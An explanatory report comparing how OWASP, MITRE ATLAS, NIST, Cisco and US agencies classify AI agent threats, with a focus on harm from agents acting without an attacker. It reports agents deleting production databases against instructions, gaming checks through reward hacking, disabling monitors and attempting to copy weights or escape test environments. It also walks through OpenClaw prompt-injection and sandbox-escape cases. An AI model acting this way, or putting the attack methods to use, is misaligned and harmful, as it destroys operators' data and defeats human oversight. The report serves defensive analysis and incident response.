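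OWASP uses "actor" to describe what a model is able to do, not where harm originates, so a hijacked agent is also an actor. The LLM list describes excessive agency at level 3 and refers readers elsewhere for rogue agents. A team that reads only that list and overlooks the reference misses level 5.

The edition's general advice is also about outsiders deceiving the model. Its leaders urge developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool it. In OWASP (2026), the September announcement of the list, its founder Steve Wilson stated the principle more broadly as "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled", which also covers failures that involve no attacker. Neither phrase quite fits an agent that understands its instructions and acts against them, although limiting what the model can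 reach would help against such an agent too.

The new incident data gave some support to the worry about harm without attackers. Voters had ranked misinformation, meaning false output that people or programs rely on, near the bottom, but the incident data put it near the top. It moved from ninth place to seventh. Invicti points out that a wrong answer leads to a wrong action when an agent acts on it. Mend.io, another security vendor, concludes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners are attuned to attackers, while the most expensive failures have "no attacker in them at all".

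The data don't fully support the second half of that conclusion. OWASP's record shows how often failures occur, but frequent failures aren't necessarily serious. A false statement is also much weaker evidence of misalignment than sabotage would be.

Prompt injection, by contrast, kept first place because of the vote, although the incident record alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says few successful attacks reach public databases because companies fight injection so hard. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners had overestimated the danger, and we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

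### What the Agent Control Standard adds

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) specifies a mechanism for restricting and monitoring agents, which a Top 10 tells developers to do without specifying how. Contributors including Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity launched it on 27 May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance*. They later donated it to OWASP, which announced the donation in September. The standard is open source, and no single company owns it.

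OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes hooks, which are points in an agent's work where other software can intervene. Agent platform makers build the hooks, and each company writes the policies that apply at them, so the same policy can work on agents from different suppliers.

The Agent Control Standard describes a separate program, called a Guardian Agent, that can permit, deny or modify each action as it happens. Suppose a coding agent issues a command to erase a storage volume. The hook passes the command to the guardian, which finds a rule against destructive commands in production and blocks the command before it runs, however fast the agent works. The standard also requires a record of every step and an up-to-date inventory of the models, tools and memory stores the agent uses.

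Like the definition of excessive agency, this mechanism does not depend on why the agent misbehaved. The guardian would stop the same command whether the agent was confused, hijacked or rogue. The mechanism improves on written prohibitions like those PocketOS relied on, because the agent no longer decides whether to obey.

The guardian can judge only what passes through a hook. An agent that finds a stray password and connects to a database by another route may escape it, so companies still need to limit the agent's permissions tightly. Mend.io, which sells checking tools of its own, argues that a guardian built on the same model family as the agent shares its blind spots. OWASP also wants agents to reveal "what they did and why". A recorder outside the agent can show what it did, but the agent's own account may be the only source for its reasons.

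The table gives the highest level that the wording of each entry reaches on the threat-source scale.

| Edition | Entry | Level | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10, 2023 | Excessive agency (8th) | 3 | Fewer tools and permissions; a person approves all actions |
| LLM Top 10, 2025 | Excessive agency (6th) | 3 | Fewer tools and permissions; a person approves high-impact actions |
| Agentic Top 10, December 2025 | ASI01, agent goal hijack | 2 | Content checks, least privilege, monitoring, separation of duties |
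| Agentic Top 10, December 2025 | ASI10, rogue agents | 5 | Behavioural monitoring, sandboxing, kill switches |
| LLM Top 10, 2026 | Excessive agency (3rd) | 3 | Fewer tools and permissions; a person approves sensitive, irreversible actions |

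## How have the MITRE and NIST catalogues of attacks changed for agents?

OWASP's lists each name ten broad risks. MITRE and NIST publish longer catalogues that break attacks into steps, for the people who have to detect or block them. Both have added a good deal about agents since 2025. The additions cover what an attacker can do to an agent or through it, so the catalogues have stayed at levels 1 and 2 of the threat-source scale, while OWASP's agentic list has reached level 5.

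### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE modelled ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, on the older ATT&CK. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an adversary's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower variants called sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defence against one or more techniques. A case study describes an incident, or a researcher's demonstration, as a sequence of techniques.

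Suppose an attacker wants to get customer data out of a company that uses an AI sales agent. MITRE calls this tactic exfiltration, moving stolen data out of the victim's systems. One technique is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", in which the attacker prompts the agent to use a tool that can write data and hides the stolen data in the output, such as an email, a customer record or a generated image. The theft then looks like the agent's ordinary work. One of MITRE's mitigations is to have a person approve the agent's actions.

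This technique is one of 14 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. In the list that Zenity published, every description begins with "Adversaries may", and the agent is always something the adversaries attack or use. They may, for example, manipulate an agent's memory, change its configuration files, find out which tools it has, or learn which incoming emails activate it.

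### From 30 techniques to 101

ATLAS centres on the adversary because ATT&CK does. ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of 2020, and its website opened in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021). MITRE took 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK, so most of the catalogue's headings were stages of an attack by a human intruder.

MITRE added the 14 agent entries in the autumn of 2025, in version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data. Its *Updates* (2025), the catalogue's changelog, lists totals of 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Ten of the 14 entries describe ways to find out what an agent can reach, or to steal passwords and data through it. The other four describe ways to make lasting changes to the agent's behaviour, for example by planting a false memory that carries over into future sessions.

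In the same release, MITRE renamed an older technique from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". ATLAS still describes the technique as something an adversary makes the agent do, but the new name, unlike the old one, could also describe tool use without an attack, such as when an agent makes a bad decision of its own.

ATLAS kept growing quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by a security vendor, cites the changelog for a total of 84 techniques and 42 case studies in November 2025. MITRE (2026) had 101 techniques under 16 tactics in its data release of 27 May. (The training organisation EC-Council gives a figure of 170, which probably includes sub-techniques.)

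MITRE also announced a faster, monthly release schedule in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Cunningham and Dotter credited 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, with supporting the latest phase of work, which produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They wrote that agents create "new opportunities for adversaries" and also bring new risks to an organisation. Those risks could include errors an agent makes without an attacker's involvement, but they did not develop the point.

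The first MITRE ATLAS update of 2026 included SesameOp, a conventional security backdoor, or hidden way into a computer. Its operators sent it commands through OpenAI's programming interface for building assistants, so the traffic blended in with legitimate use of AI. This did not require any model to misbehave. Zenity (2026), which contributed the case study, links the method with espionage.

### The OpenClaw investigation

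OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks across a user's systems without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February, covering four cases from about the previous two weeks.

On 25 January a security researcher reported that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were exposed on the public internet. The researcher could read the agent's configuration file, which gave access to passwords for connected applications. The researcher also gained full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran, by giving the agent orders through its chat window.

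A day later, researchers showed how to attack OpenClaw through a "skill", an add-on that users share on a public registry. They hid a malicious prompt in one to get the agent to run harmful code, so the skill did not have to break into anything itself. They also exploited flaws in a programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.

In the 1 February case, a single click on a malicious link let an intruder, within milliseconds, switch off the setting that makes OpenClaw ask its user for confirmation, break out of the container and run commands on the host computer. Two days later, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated that hidden instructions on a web page could be added to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads every time it works. An attacker could then keep sending the agent commands from a remote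 server.

MITRE used the four cases to draw a graph of the routes an attacker could take. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the aim was to find "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on, since blocking one can stop several attacks. The most common techniques were prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. An agent that causes damage unprompted needs only its tools, so defences focused on prompt injection would not stop it.

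All four cases are at level 2. MITRE singled out OpenClaw because it can make decisions and act without continuous oversight. This autonomy would also let OpenClaw cause damage by mistake, but in its investigation MITRE treats autonomy as a feature that attackers abuse.

MITRE comes close to recognizing accidental harm in one technique, "Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation", where it observes that OpenClaw requires no approval for destructive commands, "even when influenced by old, untrusted memory". An old memory can be wrong without anyone having planted it. An agent might remember that a folder holds test files, fail to notice that a colleague has since moved live data there, and delete the data. MITRE identified the weakness that would allow this accident but listed it as something an adversary could exploit.

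### What makes a technique "mature"

MITRE introduced a rating called technique maturity in version 5.0.0 of its catalogue. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic demonstration or a red team exercise, in which security staff act as attackers. It is "realized" only if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Users can filter the catalogue by these ratings, and Cunningham and Dotter recommend using the filter to set priorities.

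MITRE gives an attack technique its top rating only if a threat actor has used it, so accidents don't count, however many occur. In February 2026 it gave data destruction through an agent's tools the lower rating of "demonstrated", although Replit's agent had wiped a live business database seven months earlier. No threat actor was behind that deletion or the one at PocketOS two months after the rating.

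This is correct for judging what attackers do, but a security team with a small budget might filter for realized techniques and postpone the rest. It would then put off work on agents that destroy data, even though companies had already lost data this way. A small change to the definition would prevent this, such as adding a separate mark for harm that has occurred in practice without an attacker.

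### Can ATLAS or ATT&CK record a model acting alone?

Some of the entries could also describe an agent acting with no attacker behind it. ATLAS has one technique, "Valid Accounts", for the use of genuine credentials and another for data destruction. Without the words "Adversaries may", the two together would describe most of the PocketOS deletion.

The beginning of the incident is harder to place, because an attack in ATLAS normally starts with an outsider getting in and the PocketOS agent was already inside. This affects which defences a team would choose. For data destruction, MITRE suggests tighter tool permissions, human approval, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and limits on tool use when the agent has read untrusted data. Permissions and approval could have helped at PocketOS, but the limits on tool use would not have, because accounts of the case mention no untrusted data.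 A team reading the entry can't tell which of these defences also work without an attacker.

Tactics are also hard to apply to agents, because each one describes what an adversary wants. Aikido's account of rogue agents includes a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups to save money. ATLAS would place the deletion under the tactic "Impact", which covers attempts to disrupt or destroy a system. That fits the result but not the agent's purpose. An analyst who took the tactic literally would look for sabotage and might miss the badly chosen goal that led to the deletion.

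None of the 14 agent entries from 2025 or the OpenClaw cases records a model acting alone. The same is true of the changes MITRE highlighted in ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the biggest change as wider coverage of "recent adversary activity and tradecraft". The release adds AI-related techniques and a campaign in which intruders used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

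ATT&CK links its techniques to 182 groups, 61 campaigns and 971 pieces of software. An agent that broke into a system unprompted would belong to no group, and nobody would have planned the campaign. MITRE could list the agent as software, but in ATT&CK, software is something an adversary uses.

AI companies use ATT&CK in the same way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies a year of Anthropic's investigations into malicious uses of AI by ATT&CK technique. Its results cast doubt on judging how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication or range of techniques, presumably because AI can now supply both. The attacker in this analysis is still a person or group using the model for help.

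Cisco, which makes networking and security products, has shown that a catalogue of this type can include an agent acting alone. It published the first version of its own taxonomy in December 2025. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company argued that existing frameworks were only partial solutions and that ATLAS and OWASP's lists covered agents only to a limited extent. Cisco's first version also had no separate class for agents that go wrong by themselves, though it marked which of its threats applied to agents.

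Nine months later Cisco added that class. *Evolving With Agentic Risk* calls it "Agentic Autonomy Failures" and applies it to an agent that diverges "without an identifiable external instruction". The class has three techniques. In "excessive agency", the agent exceeds the authority it was given, for instance by skipping an approval. In "goal drift", it replaces its task with a different one or gradually weakens its own limits. In "reward hacking", it pursues the appearance of success, including by bypassing a check on its work.

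OWASP uses "excessive agency" for a fault by the developer, even if the agent never exceeds the powers it was given, while Cisco uses the term for an agent that oversteps. Cisco puts the Replit deletion in this class because the agent ignored a freeze on changes, with no attacker or exploit involved. If a company compared its incident records under the two schemes, its counts of "excessive agency" would cover different things.

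The new class is at level 4, rising to level 5 if the agent gets around a check on its own work. Cisco also recommends controls for the class, including approval for consequential actions, limits on network access and independent verification of results. It separates the class from goal hijacking because "the controls you would build for each are different". A case counts as hijacking if a user, an attacker or a poisoned document supplied the new direction.

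Applying that rule correctly depends on how well the incident is investigated. "Identifiable" is a sensible word, because nobody can prove that an agent received no hidden instruction, but it means that a hijacking with poor logs can be classified as goal drift. The format is also an imperfect fit, because Cisco calls its top-level headings objectives and an autonomy failure is nobody's objective. The arrangement still works, so the layout of ATLAS would not prevent MITRE from adding a similar class. However, MITRE would have to widen the subject of the catalogue, which Cunningham and Dotter define as the "tactics, techniques, and mitigations" of adversaries who target AI.

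### Three editions of NIST's taxonomy

NIST's catalogue classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker wants, what they can control and how much they know. It also discusses defences for each type.

The E2023 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) came out in January 2024. Its keywords include "chatbot" and "large language model" but neither "agent" nor "misalignment". It groups attacks by whether they damage a system's availability, its integrity or people's privacy, and adds a class called abuse for generative AI, which produces text or images. GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* explains abuse as repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends through indirect prompt injection, in which the harmful text is contained in something the model reads. This edition therefore already reached level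 2. Oprea said that most of the attacks were "fairly easy to mount" and required little knowledge of the system.

NIST announced that the next edition, E2025, restructured the material on generative AI and added an index of attacks and defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible goals for an attacker of generative AI: stopping others from using the system (availability), making it work for the attacker's purposes (integrity), obtaining restricted information (privacy) and getting around the owner's restrictions on its use (misuse).

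The newer edition of NIST's catalogue lists four attacker capabilities. Control of training data lets an attacker corrupt what the model learns, and query access lets them send it prompts, as any customer can. Control of resources lets them alter the web pages or documents the model will read, and control of the model lets them change its parameters. The 2024 edition classed indirect prompt injection as abuse, but the newer index lists it under availability, integrity and privacy, depending on what the attacker does with it.

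The 2025 edition covers agents in more detail. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an agent repeatedly acts on a model's output and feeds the result back to the model. Harmful text from an untrusted source can enter this loop and "hijack the agent into performing adversary-specified actions". The edition also has a section on agent security, but it takes up less than a page of the roughly 60-page main text.

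NIST's index has an entry for "Misaligned Outputs", but it covers only misalignment caused by an attacker. NIST classes the entry as an integrity violation, which Vassilev and colleagues define as forcing a system to fail at its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. A model that pursued a wrong aim it had picked up in training would not qualify.

In the executive summary of its report, NIST acknowledges that flaws in design and implementation can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use", such as inaccuracy, but explicitly excludes these flaws from the report's scope. A misaligned model fits this description reasonably well, though it is a much more serious example than inaccuracy.

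The 2025 edition also refers to harmful behaviour that no attacker created. Vassilev and colleagues write that training on large amounts of data gives models some "capabilities and tendencies" that their developers do not want, and that further training can curb them. They are concerned that an attacker could undo this further training and bring the harmful capabilities back. They do not discuss what a model with such tendencies might do if nobody interfered with it.

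Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to regard models as "untrusted system components" and to design applications accordingly. This would limit the damage from any bad output, whatever its cause. But they recommend it to reduce the risk from outputs that an attacker controls, so it doesn't count here as a control for unprompted damage.

The narrow scope is unlikely to be due to a lack of awareness. Maia Hamin of what was then the US AI Safety Institute and Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute helped write the 2025 edition, and both institutes study risks from advanced models. The edition covers adversarial machine learning, an established research field that studies attacks.

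On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of the third edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026), now numbered SP 2400-102 E2026. The draft is "focused on attacks on Agentic SI Systems", according to NIST (2026), and has a separate index for them. In 20 months, agents have gone from part of one page to the main subject.

The basic scheme has changed less. The abstract is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and it still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The keywords still include "chatbot" but not "agent". Neither the abstract nor NIST's announcement mentions misalignment or harm without an attacker. On that evidence the draft is at level 2, with much more detail about agents than either earlier edition. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so the final wording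 may differ.

### Should an attack catalogue cover acts without an attacker?

There is a good case for leaving the catalogues as they are. Defenders use ATLAS to learn what attackers do, and its entries are useful because they describe methods that other attackers can copy. If a poisoned skill works against OpenClaw, someone will probably try it against another agent, but an agent's odd decision in one company's staging environment may never recur in the same form. Besides the sentence on scope, Vassilev and colleagues also wrote in the NIST report that their terms were a starting point and were not meant to be exhaustive.

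Adding failures that no attacker caused could make the catalogues less useful for their main purpose. Analysts use ATT&CK to work out which group is behind an intrusion from the techniques it used, and records of agents that took the same actions by accident would make that harder. OWASP and Cisco already have entries for these failures.

Many defenders mistakenly treat a catalogue of attacks as a complete list of what they should worry about. Teams often colour in a copy of the ATT&CK matrix to show which techniques they can detect, and may take a fully coloured "heatmap" as a sign that they are safe. An entry in MITRE's *Blog Posts* covers ways of looking beyond the heatmap. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Sundar directs research, has also warned that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques "can mask gaps" in how well the defences work.

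These warnings concern how well teams defend against the techniques on the map. A threat that isn't on the map is harder to notice because it has no square to leave blank. A team could cover every agent technique in ATLAS by filtering hostile text and protecting its configuration files, and still let an agent delete live data without approval.

The way people describe ATLAS encourages this use. Cunningham and Dotter call it the "definitive knowledge base" for what adversaries do to AI. Vectra AI's guide drops the restriction to adversaries and calls it the "definitive machine learning security framework for AI threat modeling". The consultancy Thoughtworks also recommends it to software teams for threat modelling. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) argues that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". This is a fair point in favour of ATLAS, but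 it also suggests that a team using only ATLAS's vocabulary would overlook risks that ATLAS doesn't name.

Nobody knows how many teams rely on an attack catalogue alone. Large companies usually combine several frameworks, and the banks that help write ATLAS probably do too. The danger is greater for a small company that works through one well-known list. A merged catalogue several times as long would do little for such a company, but a notice at the front of the list about what it leaves out and where to find the missing material would help.

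OWASP partly does this by referring readers from its LLM list to its agentic list. NIST's 2025 edition mentions the omission in its sentence on scope but doesn't refer readers to another source. By the 2026 draft, NIST had a suitable document of its own to recommend. Three weeks earlier, NIST, NSA and CISA had defined an "uninstructed" action as one that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed.

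## How did US agencies come to define an incident whose source is the model?

In January 2026 a centre at NIST asked the public about the security risks of agents, including the risk from models that do harm when nobody has attacked or tampered with them. In May, NIST staff put this behaviour in the same category as hallucination and criminal misuse. But in October, NIST, the NSA and CISA named the resulting event an "SI control incident" and recommended ways to handle it.

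### The request of January 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with industry on the testing and security of advanced AI, published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January. A request for information is a list of questions that anyone may answer. It imposes no requirements, but an agency can use the answers when it writes guidance.

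CAISI asked for comments on agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excluded ordinary chatbots, people's use of agents for cyberattacks, and weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login mechanisms.

That left three kinds of risk. The first was adversarial attacks, such as prompt injection and training data poisoning, and the second was backdoors deliberately placed in a model. The third was that "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity", which CAISI illustrated with specification gaming and the pursuit of misaligned objectives.

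Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy treated reward hacking as a safety issue, and later documents mostly followed it. CAISI instead considered what the behaviour damages. A customer database is equally unavailable whether an agent erases it to meet a storage target or a thief erases it, so by this reasoning both deletions are security problems. The request, which does not mention concealment, is at level 4 on the threat-source scale because it includes harmful acts by a model that nobody has attacked.

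CAISI still committed to little on misalignment. The opening summary of its request refers only to "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", and the staff research it cites is about hijacking. The questions use the broad phrase "threats, risks, or vulnerabilities" and mention prompt injection by name, but not misalignment. A few could apply to either problem, such as the one on how well companies can roll back an agent's unwanted actions. Because the document is a request, CAISI asks about controls but doesn't prescribe any.

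Four days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* stated more plainly that a model's own actions can damage security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The notice also moved poisoned training data from the group of attacks to a group for insecure models. CAISI evidently had some trouble separating an attack from its lasting effects, but it described the uncompromised model in nearly the same way both times.

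### What the replies settled

The comment period closed on 9 March. Some respondents directly addressed the threat from a model that no attacker has compromised. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, put "Rogue Action" first among four security concerns. *RFC AI Agent Security* objected that an agent doesn't have to be misaligned to be a threat. For example, an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts is already enforcing its rules inconsistently.

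NIST published its own account of the replies in May. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to promote standards, help companies share information and explain how to put the principles into practice.

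The abstract of that summary does not separate CAISI's three kinds of risk or mention uncompromised models. The commenters who agreed about "novel security threats" could therefore all have had only prompt injection in mind, so their agreement is weak evidence that they accepted the model itself as a source of harm.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common position, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and the trade group USTelecom, was to extend NIST's existing frameworks rather than build a new one. This is sensible for companies that already work with those frameworks, but it also means inheriting their definitions. NIST's definition of an incident came from a 2014 statute that describes harm to information systems without specifying where the harm started.

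### The May workshop

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to include AI in the standards and practices that incident response teams use. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. In its invitation, NIST described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk".

Two NIST staff members opened the day with a proposal for sorting such incidents. One of them, Peter Cihon of CAISI, had been the contact for the January request and helped write the summary of replies. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories:

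- *AI Under Attack*, in which an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. The slides describe this as "AI as the object", and the examples include prompt injection, stolen models and poisoned data.
- *Misuse or malfunction*, in which the use or failure of an AI system causes harm. This is "AI as the subject". The examples of misuse include help with a bioweapon. Those of malfunction include hallucination, sycophancy (a model flattering its user, here to the point of encouraging delusions), reward hacking and specification gaming.

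The second category covers harm "aside from compromise of security properties". Read literally, that phrase excludes threats to confidentiality, availability and integrity. But by May the category included specification gaming, which CAISI had called a threat to those properties in January.

Suppose an agent needs data for a report and breaks into a colleague's server to get it. Nobody attacked the agent, so this is not AI under attack. Yet the harm is a compromise of security, which the malfunction category seems to exclude. Raunak and Cihon may have meant only the security of the AI system itself, in which case the break-in would count as a malfunction. But their working definition of an attack on AI, borrowed from a playbook by a CISA-led partnership with industry, mentions no adversary. It covers any occurrence that endangers an AI system, or another system that the AI enables or creates,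 "without lawful authority".

Grouping misuse with malfunction also makes it harder to plan a response. If a customer uses a model to prepare an attack, the developer can close the customer's account. But if an agent games its task, the customer has done nothing wrong, and closing the account would not change the agent's behaviour.

Raunak and Cihon announced two workstreams along the same lines. One would update NIST's guidance on cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. An incident in which an agent erased a rental company's records would have fallen under the second workstream, where it would have seemed minor compared with one involving a bioweapon. In their slides, Raunak and Cihon presented this plan as a first sketch and asked participants whether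 the existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different.

NIST's report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, came out on 2 November. According to NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on SI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The May slides did not list unintended actions separately. NIST still plans to revise the guidance on cybersecurity incidents, and will also explore new resources to help model developers prepare. Its list also includes monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing, and working out who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users.

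### The definition of October 2026

The *Key Practices*, which are more specific, came out before that report, on 16 October. NIST's centre, by then renamed for super intelligence, wrote them with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA. Johnson reports that, the summer before, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

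NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight, and can be "explicit or implicit". The incident can happen while a company is developing, evaluating or using an agent, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

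An action is "uninstructed" if the agent takes it without direction from the operator "or any adversarial source." The 2014 statute instead depends on lawful authority, so a lawyer could argue over what the PocketOS agent's access token permitted. The token hardly matters under the October definition. The deletion of the production database was uninstructed because nobody had told the agent to do it.

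The definition does not depend on the agent's motives. An agent that erases a live database has taken an uninstructed action whether it confused two file names or understood its instruction and ignored it. Either case is a control incident if the damage is significant and the operator had a rule, even an unwritten one, against the action.

The agencies also reached level 5 by including measures that "ensure human oversight". An agent that turns off its own monitor has compromised such a measure, even if it does no further damage.

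A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. For example, an agent under test might find a working password for an outside system and finish its task without using it. The outside system is unaffected, but the password should not have been in the test environment. The agencies want companies to look at near-misses because they can reveal such gaps before anyone gets hurt.

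The agencies set no threshold for "significant". They tell each organisation to set its own severity scores and list severity scoring as an area for future work. "Implicit" policies are useful because no operator can write down every act it would object to, but an operator embarrassed by a vague instruction could also claim afterwards that an implicit policy had existed. The definitions do not specify who the operator is when one company's agent runs on another company's model.

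### Two footnotes

The most consequential distinctions are in the footnotes. According to one, actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or "an intentionally backdoored model" count as instructed and are "not treated as the primary cause of an SI control incident".

The agencies count a hijacked agent as instructed because it obeyed somebody, even though its operator would say that it disobeyed. The definition therefore excludes two of CAISI's three January risks and leaves only the risk from uncompromised models. It also splits the May category of misuse and malfunction. Specification gaming can be a control incident, but a person's use of an agent to plan a crime is not one, because the person instructed the agent.

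The other footnote compares the new term with the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that a control incident originates in an SI system, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by the system or information it harms. That could be an AI system, a payroll server or a file of customer addresses.

An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, because the first is defined by its source and the second by its target. The footnote's example is an agent that compromises another organisation's information system without authorisation or direction. A control incident can also fall outside cybersecurity, as when an agent moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes financial transactions without permission. In May an incident had to go into one category or the other, but the October scheme allows an investigator to record the source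 of the harm and what it damaged separately.

Four invented cases show how the rules sort events.

| Case | Did anyone direct the action? | SI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious email makes an assistant forward confidential files | Yes, the attacker | No | Yes |
| An agent repairing a test system erases the live customer database, against its instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
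| An agent asked to collect price quotes places an order and pays for it | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| An agent under test tries to copy its model to an outside server, and a network gateway blocks it | No | Near-miss | Possibly |

The answers would be the same if a backdoor had made the assistant in the first case forward the files, even if the person who planted it had left years before. In the case of the quotes, a company whose acceptable use policy covers purchases could argue that the statute also applies, because the statute includes violations of such policies.

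The blocked copy is harder to classify. The gateway stopped it, which suggests a near-miss. But if the operator had told the agent not to contact outside servers, the attempt itself broke an explicit rule, and some investigators would call it an incident. The statute's older definition covers imminent threats as well as actual harm, so the attempt could count as a full incident under that definition and only a near-miss under the new one.

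Incidents with mixed causes will be harder to classify than any of these. Suppose an attacker's message tells an agent to fetch one file. The agent finds the file locked and, without further prompting, breaks into an administrator's account to open it. The attacker directed the theft but perhaps not the break-in. The agencies' term "primary cause" lets investigators treat this as an attack that included an uninstructed action, but the agencies gave no rule for deciding which cause is primary.

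Applying the definition also requires good records. The agencies' definition depends on whether an outside instruction existed, whereas Cisco's rule depends only on whether one can be identified. To be sure that it had a control incident, a company has to rule out a hidden message in everything the agent read, possibly over several days of work.

### Ten practices

The practices follow five stages of incident management, and NIST, NSA and CISA link them to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework.

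In the *prepare* stage, organisations design technical controls (practice 1) and get their staff ready to respond (practice 2). The technical controls include least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and a strict list of the network addresses an agent may contact, with all permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Agents should get clear instructions on the scope and limits of their task. Organisations also need a way to block or terminate an agent quickly, and a policy that sets the response to particular scenarios and allows software to enforce it automatically. For staff, the agencies recommend drills, criteria for recognising an incident, a channel for outsiders to report one, and partnerships with independent auditors.

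In the *detect* stage, organisations monitor for unexpected activity (3) and check and protect the monitors (4). To *respond*, they collect and analyse evidence (5) and shut down the undesired activity (6). To *recover*, they verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume (7). To *report*, they coordinate with affected parties (8), notify the government (9) and share information publicly (10).

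Evidence, drills and least privilege also help against human intruders, and the agencies say they are building on established practice. In this document, however, these measures count as controls for unprompted damage because the agencies connect them to control incidents, which by definition are not primarily caused by an attacker.

A few of the recommendations would make little sense without a threat at level 4 or 5:

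- *Limits on communication between agents.* The agencies want agents confined to their intended channels "to prevent unauthorized coordination". An attacker might exploit a channel between agents, but coordination is something the agents would do among themselves.
- *Restrictions on copying and unmonitored running.* Organisations should look for ways in which activity could persist after it ought to have ended, and pay particular attention to channels for copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or for running the model where no monitor can see it. Thieves also want weights. Running a model unobserved matters chiefly if the model might behave differently there.
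- *Care with AI testers.* The agencies advise testing controls with both people and SI systems, but using SI systems only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems". They treat the tester as another possible source of harm.
- *Containment before restarting.* After an ordinary intrusion, a company removes the intruder and restores its systems. After a control incident, the system it wants to restart is the one that caused the damage. The agencies therefore put containment first, and Johnson reports that they want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

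Giving agents clear instructions, as advised, helps when an agent would stay within its limits if it knew them. Written instructions also make it easier to establish afterwards what the operator told the agent to do. But instructions do nothing against an attacker, who will supply others, and little against an agent that ignores them. PocketOS had written instructions and still lost its database, which is a good reason to have the gateway and the kill mechanism as well.

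### Who the practices leave out

The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they apply especially to models that are unreleased or run with reduced safeguards. Developers have good reason to be careful with such models, since testers may switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. The definition of a control incident also covers agents in everyday use, but the advice on handling one is aimed at a small number of laboratories.

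The agencies were not quite consistent about who should follow the advice. The *Key Practices* say that it "may also apply" to companies that deploy highly capable agents. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged "all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt it. A rental-software company could follow the advice on least privilege and network access, but it could do little about copies of a model's weights, which it has probably never held.

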